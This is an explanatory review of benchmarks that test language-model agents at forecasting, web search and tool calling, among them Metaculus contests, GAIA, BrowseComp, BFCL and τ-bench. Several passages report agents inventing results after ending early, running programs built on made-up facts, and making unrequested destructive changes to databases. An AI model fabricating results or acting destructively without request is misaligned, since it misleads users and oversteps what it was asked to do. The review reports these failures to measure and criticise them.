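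The forecasting site Metaculus ran live contests between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros. Outside developers built the bots on language models. The questions were about future events and had no public crowd forecast to copy. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024), Metaculus explained how it would choose a team from the best bots before it knew all the outcomes. The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

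In the third quarter of 2024, 55 bots entered, and the comparison covered 113 questions. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports that the bot team scored −11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.8 to −0.7. A forecaster who randomly said 28% or 72% for each coin flip in a series would score about that badly against one who always said 50%.

Liptay also looked at what the bots got wrong:

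- They expected too many things to happen. Events they put at 29% happened 12% of the time.
- They discriminated less well. Their average forecast was 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, compared with 36 points for the Pros.
- Their probabilities didn't add up. The chance that the value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion should equal the chance of its landing between $1.5 and $2 trillion plus the chance of its exceeding $2 trillion. On such questions, the bots' parts came to 1.24 times the whole on average. The Pros' came to 1.02 times.

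The next contest had 44 bots and 402 questions, and the comparison with the Pros used a weighted total of 96 questions. Metaculus reported a score of −8.9, with an interval from −18.8 to 1. It announced in a headline that bots were closing the gap, but later conceded that this was "a bit dramatic" because the change from −11.3 was well within the noise. The best bot was now well calibrated but still discriminated much less well than the Pros (26 points against 44).

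One question in that contest shows how much luck a single forecast can involve. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The best bot answered 3%, but it valued the company at $1.2 trillion when the correct figure was $3.6 trillion. The Pros used the correct figure and answered 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot beat the Pros on this question despite its faulty reasoning.

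Metaculus also ran four bots that differed only in their model. Their scores relative to the other entrants were 6.6 for o1-preview, 3.6 for the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.3 for GPT-4o and −9.9 for the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals for the top three overlap heavily. o1-preview had answered almost five times as many AIME questions correctly as GPT-4o. Judging from this one contest, training on problems with checkable answers seems to have helped much less with forecasting than with AIME questions.

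### Why "near human level" and "clearly behind" could both be true

The two studies described similar gaps differently. Halawi and colleagues described a gap of 0.030 to the crowd as near human level. Karger and colleagues described a gap of 0.026 to superforecasters, or 0.040 for the best model without the crowd's forecast, as a significant shortfall. The studies used different questions, so these gaps can't be used to rank the systems, but they don't suggest that one group found a far better forecaster than the other.

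The boldest claim in the February paper, that the system could beat the crowd, depends on which questions it forecast. The system beat the crowd when it forecast only questions that were still at an early stage, where the crowd's estimate was between 30% and 70% and the search had found at least five relevant articles. The researchers chose these conditions on a separate set of questions, so they weren't picking out lucky results. But the conditions left only 22% of the forecasts, on which the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Both were only slightly better than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.250, and the difference between them was only a little over 1.5 standard errors.

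Access to the crowd's forecast also affects scores, since a model can do well by repeating it. This access improved Claude's ForecastBench score from 0.136 to 0.122. ForecastBench rewarded copying further by scoring open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. The Metaculus contests withheld the crowd's forecast, so they are the better guide to a model's own judgement. An agent doing real work, however, should look up the crowd's forecast whenever there is one.

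Averaging helps because errors in different directions partly cancel. If an event happens, forecasts of 60% and 80% score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but the combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The February system averaged six forecasts, and the winning Metaculus bot made eight, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. But averaging can't supply missing knowledge. On ForecastBench, the top model entries were single forecasts, and a combination of nine forecasts from three models did not reach the top ten. The human scores were also based on medians of several people's forecasts, so people had the same advantage.

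### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The small improvement at the end of 2024 was not the start of a steady trend. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the Pros for each contest:

| Contest | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
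| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots probably did not get worse in early 2025. Each score depends on a small sample (96 of 348 questions in the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, and 99 of 297 in its *FutureEval Spring Results*), and the questions changed every time. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 probably reflects a real improvement, because it is much larger than the earlier changes and has lasted for two contests.

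The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though a sample of this size could easily miss a gap of several points in either direction. Wilson found that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. Picking good bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench followed a similar course. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still ranked superforecasters ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 (lower is better). *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports a superforecaster score of 0.081 and notes that the median public forecast had dropped to 22nd on the leaderboard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

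Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that claim. It objects that an AI tied to market prices changes its forecasts whenever the market moves, and reports that language models had not matched superforecasters in the company's client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and admits that its sample is small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. On resolved market questions, 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants had done worse than the market price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the entrants, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price. Equal scores on these questions may therefore show only that language models and superforecasters both stayed close to a good price.

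The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, avoids some of these problems but has only about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, according to standings published in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from *The Economist*, presented this as AI beating people at predicting the future.

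Cup rankings can overstate bots' skill because many people answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran on a Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also ranks it 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The leading AI entrants were specialised systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

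Alexander lists conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities still to be tested. Agents need this kind of forecast whenever they compare actions, because they have to estimate what would follow from each one.

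## Could they find information they did not have?

An agent needs facts to compare actions, but many of those facts are missing from the model's training data, out of date or known only to the user. In 2024, agents could find some facts that required one or two searches, but failed most tasks that required several websites. Models also tended to answer from memory when they should have looked something up. By late 2026, the best models answered about 90% of the questions on BrowseComp, a search test on which people answered 30%.

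### From one lookup to a search loop

Finding information involves noticing that something is missing, writing a query, choosing what to read, following leads, reconciling sources that disagree and deciding when to stop. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) describes a task that involves all of these steps. The agent had to use official figures to estimate how many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year. The researchers, who worked at FutureSearch, a start-up that does research and forecasting for clients, also did the task by hand.

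A literal search leads to a 2006 McKinsey report that puts the share of Chinese people with incomes above 100,000 yuan at around 1%. Incomes have grown a lot since then, so this is only a loose lower bound. A later academic paper implies about 7%, but it doesn't use official data. Other pages give the income of three-person households, which is a different quantity. Further searching finds a government press release with the average disposable income of each fifth of the population. The top fifth averages 95,055 yuan, so fewer than 20% of people can be above 100,000. (If 20% were, everyone in the top fifth would be above 100,000, and so would their average.) The researcher can then fit a curve to the five averages to get an estimate and stop there, because the survey data that would improve it was no longer accessible.

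The simplest way to give a model outside information is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches once, pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, and has the model answer. If x is the question, R the search engine and M the model, the answer is M(x, R(x)). This works well when searching for the words of the question finds the right page. A search loop is the ReAct loop with searching as the action, so each query can depend on everything found so far: q_t = M(x, R(q_1), …, R(q_{t−1})).

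*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which GPT-4, using a browsing tool, had to find the colour of the object that James Bond and Pussy Galore hide under at the end of *Goldfinger*. The model first searched for the colour of the "object" in the final scene. After reading a page, it searched again for the colour of the parachute and correctly answered that it was orange and white. If the model had been limited to one search, that search would have had to find both what the object was and its colour.

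### Knowing when to search

A model that doesn't recognise a gap in its knowledge has no reason to start the loop. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognise such gaps. They used SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models answered from memory, and a grader marked each reply as correct, wrong or not attempted.

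Suppose a correct answer scores one point, a wrong one loses p points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability c of being right gains c − p(1 − c) points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c > p/(1 + p). This threshold is 50% if p = 1 and 90% if p = 9. The last column below applies p = 1 to the published results.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
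|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | −14.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | −5.4 |

Every model would have scored higher by declining every question. GPT-4o almost never declined, and it scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku, a small model with far less knowledge that usually declined. For an agent that can search, Haiku's tendency to decline is much more useful.

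These scores are lower than models would get on everyday questions, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further wrong labels and duplicates and cut the set to 1,000 questions. The best model on their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions it got right and the percentage of attempted questions it got right. So even in September 2025, a leading model needed to look up many facts of this kind.

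The models gave some usable signs of uncertainty. When Wei and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a percentage, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, though all the models were overconfident. The researchers also asked each model the same question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. A developer could therefore have an agent draft an answer several times and search whenever the drafts disagree, but would have to pay for every draft.

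### GAIA

Mialon and colleagues released GAIA in November 2023 as a test for general AI assistants. It contains 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. Level 1 questions generally require up to five steps and at most one tool, level 2 questions require about five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

One level 1 question asks for the actual enrolment of a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person who wrote the question recorded these steps:

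1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search it for "h pylori acne".
4. Narrow the results to clinical trials.
5. Open the trial on *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that it ran from January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment, which is 90.

This took eight minutes. It also took more than five steps, which shows how loose the levels are.

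A level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find out which astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space, leaving out any who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", the astronaut's surname and his minutes in space. An agent can't write the second query until it has answered the first, so a mistake about the photograph makes the later steps wrong too.

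A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, ignoring only differences in formatting, so an agent that opens the right trial record but copies the wrong number scores zero.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
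| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

People scored 92% overall and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but both figures are slightly inflated. Two people checked each question, and the human score counts only questions on which at least one of them agreed with the question's author, so it could not have fallen below 50%. ChatGPT users at the time had to choose plugins themselves, and the researchers picked the ones that seemed best for each question. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, scored about 5% overall, roughly the same as GPT-4 with no tools. In 2023, then, web access helped little unless a person decided how the model should use it.

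Scores rose during 2024. *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), first posted in April, divided the work among several specialised agents and scored 45%, 21% and 6% on GAIA's three levels, or about 26% when weighted by the number of questions. Not all of the remaining failures were failures to find information, since some GAIA questions involve spreadsheets, images, audio or logic puzzles.

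### When searching lowered the score

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) focused on the open web. Its 214 tasks came from 53 people, 35 of them specialists in fields such as biology and law, and the answers were spread over 258 websites. In one task, a visitor to New York wants an early-morning fitness class, so the agent must find nearby gyms on a map and then check each gym's timetable.

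The results for GPT-4 Turbo were odd, because it did better from memory than with the web:

| Set-up | Tasks answered | Average score | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, with a worked example | 89.5% | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Google Search as a tool | 60.2% | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| SeeAct, an existing web agent | 15.5% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| SPA, the researchers' own web agent | 35.9% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
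| SPA, then memory if SPA gave no answer | 91.7% | 25.2% | 9.9% |

The scoring explains part of the difference because it gives partial credit. For a correct number A and an answer A′, the score is 1 − log₁₀(max(A, A′)/min(A, A′)), with a minimum of zero. If a nursery charges $1,000 a month and the model guesses $2,000, it still gets 0.70. A model that always guesses gets partial credit on many tasks, while one that gives up gets nothing. The difference is smaller in the column for exact answers. The model using memory alone got about 15 of the 181 test tasks exactly right, and SPA got about 10.

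The web agents mostly failed by not answering. They took a wrong route through the web, got stuck in a loop or could not operate a page, and the researchers capped every run at 30 steps. SPA did best in runs of around ten steps and scored close to zero in runs of fewer than five or more than 15. For models using Google Search as a tool, 80% of errors came from failing to retrieve the relevant information. Of the wrong answers from memory-only models, 85% were made up and the rest were out of date.

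The combination of SPA and memory reached 26.4% with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result in the study. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models from 2025 on AssistantBench, but it covers only 33 of the tasks, so each task is worth three percentage points.

Mühlbacher and colleagues read the records of their own agents and found errors of judgement. Agents that used the plain ReAct loop overlooked datasets that almost certainly contained the answer, because a useless search result looked more specific. They also struggled to decide whether to persist with one approach or switch to another. GPT-4o was especially likely to continue with an approach after finding information that made it pointless, and it repeated itself more than the Claude models did. Agents that kept an explicit plan sometimes failed to update it, then ended early and invented a result.

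Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in that study. o1-preview did extremely well on a few tasks and was mediocre on others, though it made better use of its prior knowledge. In the Chinese income task, it used the fact that China tends to publish averages for each fifth of the population to plan its search. The researchers ran each agent only once on each of eight tasks, so the ranking is much less reliable than their account of the agents' mistakes.

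### Deep research products and their sources

Most people encountered these abilities in AI search engines such as Perplexity, or in ChatGPT's web search, which answer within seconds and link to the pages they used. In December 2024, Google launched Gemini Deep Research, which spends several minutes on a series of searches and then writes a report with links. Other companies soon released similar agents, and in September 2025 *WebResearcher* (2025) compared those from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

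An answer with links is easier to check but can still be wrong. When Yoran and colleagues tested ChatGPT with web search on AssistantBench's development tasks, it got more than 90% wrong. Most often, it relied too heavily on the search results and drew a wrong answer from them. In about 15% of cases, it wrote and ran a program containing invented facts, so the answer looked like the result of a calculation.

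Even a page that plainly supports a claim may be poor evidence for it. Mühlbacher and colleagues asked their agents to trace a blog's claim that ChatGPT's mobile app had 230,000 to 250,000 paying users in October 2023. The source was revenue data from the analytics firm Appfigures, reported in a TechCrunch article. The agent had to calculate the number of users from revenue and notice whether the figures were before or after the app stores' cut. An answer that cited the blog would have linked to a page that supported the claim without showing the reader where the number came from.

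People sometimes misread their sources too. In one small check, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and only six of the answers contradicted the source that person had cited.

### Facts that only the user had

Agents can't find some information by searching. A user who wants a train to London may have a railcard that takes a third off the fare, but the agent won't find that on any website. If there is a 30% chance that the user has a railcard that would save £17 on a £52 ticket, asking saves about £5 on average and takes the user a few seconds. If the question would save only pennies, the agent should book the ticket without asking.

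The main search tests of 2024 could not measure whether agents asked for clarification when they needed it, because the designers had removed every ambiguity they could find. SimpleQA's question writers could not simply ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Mialon and colleagues found 68% of GAIA's draft questions clear enough to keep unchanged, and corrected or dropped the rest. They acknowledge that a real user would ask a vaguer question.

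In some set-ups of the FutureSearch experiment, one agent split up the work and delegated the parts to other agents, which couldn't ask questions and could only return a result or report that they had failed. The prompt required the first agent to write instructions that a stranger could follow, but most models still wrote vague requests such as "Fit a log-normal distribution to quintile data", without naming the country, the data or the purpose. o1-preview did better because it wrote longer instructions, which specified Chinese disposable income, the threshold of 100,000 yuan and the assumptions to document. People make the same mistake of leaving out facts when they delegate work to an agent.

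Developers now advertise their models' ability to ask users for missing information. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding tool, it can continue work that doesn't depend on the reply, but it waits for the user before making consequential decisions. OpenAI gives no score for this behavior.

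### BrowseComp and training on search

OpenAI introduced BrowseComp in April 2025. *Jais 3* (2026) describes it as 1,266 hard questions whose answers a model must find on the web. People recruited for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tried some of these BrowseComp questions using only web search and had to spend at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions they tried.

Models from 2024 had very little success with such questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that an open-source research agent running GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small model of 2024, got none of its test questions right. With an improved scaffold, the same model got 10% right. Anthropic's and Google's research products also scored 0% on this sample when the team tested them in 2025. OpenAI's deep research agent, released early that year, had scored from about 10% to 51.5% on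 the full benchmark, depending on how much computation it used. On *BrowseComp-V3* (2026), an offshoot that involves images, GPT-4o scored 11.4% at best and GPT-5.2 scored 36.0%.

Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from training models to search. That year, developers mostly took a model trained for other purposes and described a search tool in its prompt. From 2025, they increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on questions that required many searches.

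*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) shows that the choice of practice questions greatly affects how well a model searches. The paper used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test in which every model searches the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that changes to the live web can't affect the result. A model trained on two older sets of questions, which usually need only one or two facts, made 1.4 searches per question and got 3.0% right. Training on questions built to require longer searches apparently taught the model to keep looking, and raised these figures to 8.2 searches and 16.5%. Both versions used the same simple search engine. The second had only 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but it beat several much larger commercial models, including GPT-4.1.

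Training doesn't always help this much. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model started at 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. Training on example searches raised its score to 5.3%, standard reinforcement learning to 6.8%, and a method that also gave feedback on whole search runs to 7.7%.

Frontier models have nearly saturated BrowseComp. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave 91.2% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

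Differences of a point or two between these scores mean little, because the scaffolds differ. The *Jais 3* team, for example, used one that deletes all earlier searches and their results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens, so that the model can continue. The scaffold for Beam does something similar and also reminds the model to answer before it runs out of turns.

A larger doubt is whether the models find the answers or have already memorized them. A model that has partly memorized an answer only has to confirm it, which is far easier than finding it. *LiveBrowseComp* tests for this with 335 newer questions designed so that models can't rely on memorized information. People solved 31% of them, almost the same share as on the original, so a model that does much worse on the new set was probably relying on memorized information before.

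## Could they use software tools correctly and consistently?

An agent can retry a poor search query, but a mistake in booking a ticket or cancelling an order may be hard to undo. GPT-4o got about 80% to 90% of single tool calls right in tests, but models were much less dependable over a whole conversation. On a test of airline customer service, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 46% chance of completing a task in one attempt and a 22.5% chance of completing it four times in a row. By 2026, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of such tasks, though they did far worse on newer tests with messier information.

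### One tool call from start to finish

In the train booking, a simplified description of the search tool might look like this:

```
{"name": "search_trains",
 "description": "List trains and fares. Does not book anything.",
 "parameters": {"from": "station code, e.g. LDS",
                "to": "station code, e.g. KGX",
                "date": "YYYY-MM-DD"}}
```

The model can't see the code behind the tool, so it has only this text to go on. Its tool call might be:

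```
{"name": "search_trains",
 "arguments": {"from": "LDS", "to": "KGX", "date": "2024-12-13"}}
```

Before running the search, the scaffold checks that the tool exists and that the request has the right fields. If a field is missing, the scaffold returns an error message, and the model can correct the request on its next turn. The search result is also structured text, with a fare, an arrival time and an identifier such as "T0815" for each train. The model then searches again, asks the user a question or calls the booking tool with one of those identifiers.

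*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides tool use into separate decisions: whether to use a tool, which one to use, which fields to fill in, and what values to enter. Wrong values are especially hard to catch because the request still looks valid.

*FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025) gives a typical example. A user wanted air tickets between Rivermist and Stonebrook. One tool could look up a city's postcode, and another could buy tickets between two postcodes. The model correctly reasoned that it needed the postcodes first, but it then requested both lookups and the purchase in one batch. Because it had not yet seen the lookup results, it made up the postcodes 12345 and 67890 for the purchase. The correct ones were 83214 and 74532. Checking only the format of the purchase request would not have caught this error.

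### How models learned to call tools

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, learned from ordinary text how to use tools. A language model inserted possible tool calls at many points in a large collection of documents, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by more than a set threshold. For example, in the sentence "400 of the 1,400 passengers, or 29%, were late," a calculator call that divides 400 by 1,400 helps to predict "29%", while a calendar lookup does not. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in. The model learned when a tool was worth using without people having to label examples, but it could not use the result of one call as the input to another.

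Software functions are too numerous for a model to memorise, and their documentation keeps changing. Gorilla, a 2023 project at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this by training a model on requests paired with retrieved documentation, so that it would learn to follow the documentation provided. Slides from a University of Washington course list this retrieval-aware training alongside measuring hallucination, which here includes calls to functions that don't exist.

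Commercial developers then built the skill into their models. In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, with models trained to recognize when to reply with a call and when to reply with ordinary text. A year later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models, of which only Llama 3 lacked built-in function calling.

Each application still needed its own connection to each service. If 10 applications have to work with 20 services, developers may need to write 200 connectors. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, published in November 2024, reduces this to 30, because each application and each service has to support the protocol only once. It standardises how a service lists and describes its tools, receives calls and returns results. The model still has to choose the right tool and give it the right inputs. Zhu and Cai add that the protocol lets systems work together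 but doesn't establish that anyone can safely delegate to them.

The protocol also lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested eight models with these labels added to the tool descriptions and found no measurable change in accuracy. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The models were not told to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might work better.

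### Single calls and whole conversations

According to Salesforce's *BFCL Audio Benchmark*, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) came from the Gorilla team's need to measure function calling. The first version came out in February 2024, and Hugging Face's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (2024) dates the version with multi-turn conversations to September.

For most single calls, a program extracts the function name, arguments and data types from the model's request and compares them with the accepted answer. For other questions, the test runs the call and checks its output. Some questions offer no suitable function, so the model should not call any.

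Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Sabiá-3 Technical Report*, give these scores:

| Model | Single calls, written by experts | Single calls, contributed by users | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August) | 87.4% | 79.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.2% | 74.4% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 45.4% | 78.9% | 41.0% |
| Sabiá-3 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 7.0% |

Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, beat GPT-4o on the expert-written calls but failed nearly all the conversations, so skill at single calls doesn't guarantee skill in conversations. Its shorter context window may have hurt it in some of them. Claude's 45.4% is probably due to a formatting problem, since it did well on the user-contributed calls. Kovalenko and Redchych found a more extreme case, where a model scored 0% because the benchmark's software could not find any calls in its output. GPT-4o made a call in about 17% of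 the cases where no function was suitable.

The multi-turn test has four sets of 200 conversations involving simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The November version of GPT-4o scored 55.5% on the basic set and 51.0% when the services returned a lot of extra text, according to *FunReason-MT Technical Report*. It scored 34.5% when a function it needed was missing at first, and 29.0% when the user left out a necessary detail.

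Compounding errors could explain the drop on the basic set. Its reference solutions average 5.7 calls per conversation, so a model that got each call right 87% of the time, independently, would complete about 45% of conversations (0.87^5.7), which is lower than GPT-4o's actual score. The results with missing functions and details suggest a more specific weakness, because in those tests the model had to notice that it could not yet do what the user wanted.

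BFCL's checker also has flaws. After each turn, it compares the state of the simulated services with the state the reference solution produces, and ignores extra calls that leave no difference between the two. The simulated users follow a fixed script and can't answer questions, so a model that asks "Shall I delete this?" fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the conversations and failed any that contained an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated change. On the basic set, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for function calling, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead.

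The researchers also added a simulated user who could answer. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with permission for every such call. This is less serious than it sounds, because the users had already asked for those actions and many people would find it annoying to be asked to confirm them.

Multi-turn scores are a poor guide to general ability. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 28.5% while a specialised model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.1%, so familiarity with this sort of test seems to matter a lot. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% on the four sets. Scores on single calls have hardly changed. Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* reports a score of about 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the expert-written single calls, close to GPT-4o's score in 2024.

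### τ-bench: a customer, a policy and a database

A tool call can match the reference answer and still break a company's rules. τ-bench, released in June 2024, tests whether agents follow such rules while talking to a customer. Shunyu Yao, who also led the work on ReAct, built it with colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

A language model plays a customer with a persona and a goal, such as changing to an earlier flight. The agent can learn these only through conversation. It receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer required information.

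In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable, however much the customer insists. In that case, the database should be unchanged at the end.

GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. In the failed conversations that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent often put the wrong value into a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. It also made decisions that broke the policy, and sometimes handled only part of a multi-part request.

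### pass^k and what it means for a business

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, six successes in eight attempts give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

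The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best, but not customer service, where a customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't benefit from other attempts that would have succeeded.

Two agents with the same 60% success rate can differ widely in consistency. If each attempt at every task has an independent 0.6 chance of success, pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017. If the agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, pass^8 is 0.6.

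Actual results fall between these two cases. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25%, compared with 2% if attempts with a 61.2% success rate were independent and 61.2% if they were perfectly consistent. The table below shows the airline tasks in more detail, using the leaderboard in GitHub's *τ-bench*. Its last three rows are calculations for comparison.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
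|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Every task succeeds 46% of the time | 46.0% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| 46% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 20% always succeed, 50% succeed half the time, 30% never | 45.0% | 32.5% | 26.3% | 23.1% |

The last row matches Claude's results very closely. Other mixtures would fit too, but they must all include some tasks that Claude could do almost every time and many that it could do only sometimes. Part of this inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, whose wording also changes from one attempt to the next.

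A business with 1,000 requests like these would see about 540 failures however they were distributed, but the distribution affects whether it can predict them. If the same requests always failed, the business could send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. If every request failed about half the time, staff would have to check all of the agent's work. With Claude's mixture, the business could automate about a fifth of request types, give about a third to staff and check the agent's work on the others.

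A successful demonstration is weak evidence of which group a request belongs to. Claude's chance of succeeding at a task again was 71% (32.6/46.0) after one success and 86% after three in a row. A business would therefore have to try each type of request many times before trusting the agent with it.

But consistency is of little use without accuracy. A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, compares 13 agents. The least accurate (21.3%) had the most consistent outcomes, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

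### Faults in the scoring

On τ-bench, when the right answer is to refuse a request, an agent passes the database check if it leaves the database unchanged, whether or not it looked at the booking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that ends every conversation immediately would score 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on retail. Its score would be the same for pass^8 or any other k, because it always does nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which uses τ-bench to measure reliability, is therefore too generous when it calls the check rigorous.

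GPT-4o's original airline score of 35.2% was lower than that. Unless the tasks changed in between, GPT-4o must sometimes have altered bookings that it should have left alone. Some of the tasks that Claude always passed may also have needed no action.

Other faults made agents look worse than they were. The Princeton page lists problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent could handle such a task correctly and still be marked as failing. With so many doubtful tasks, the four-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o means very little. Test tasks also leaked into one agent's worked examples, and Princeton's leaderboard removed that agent's results in December 2025, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

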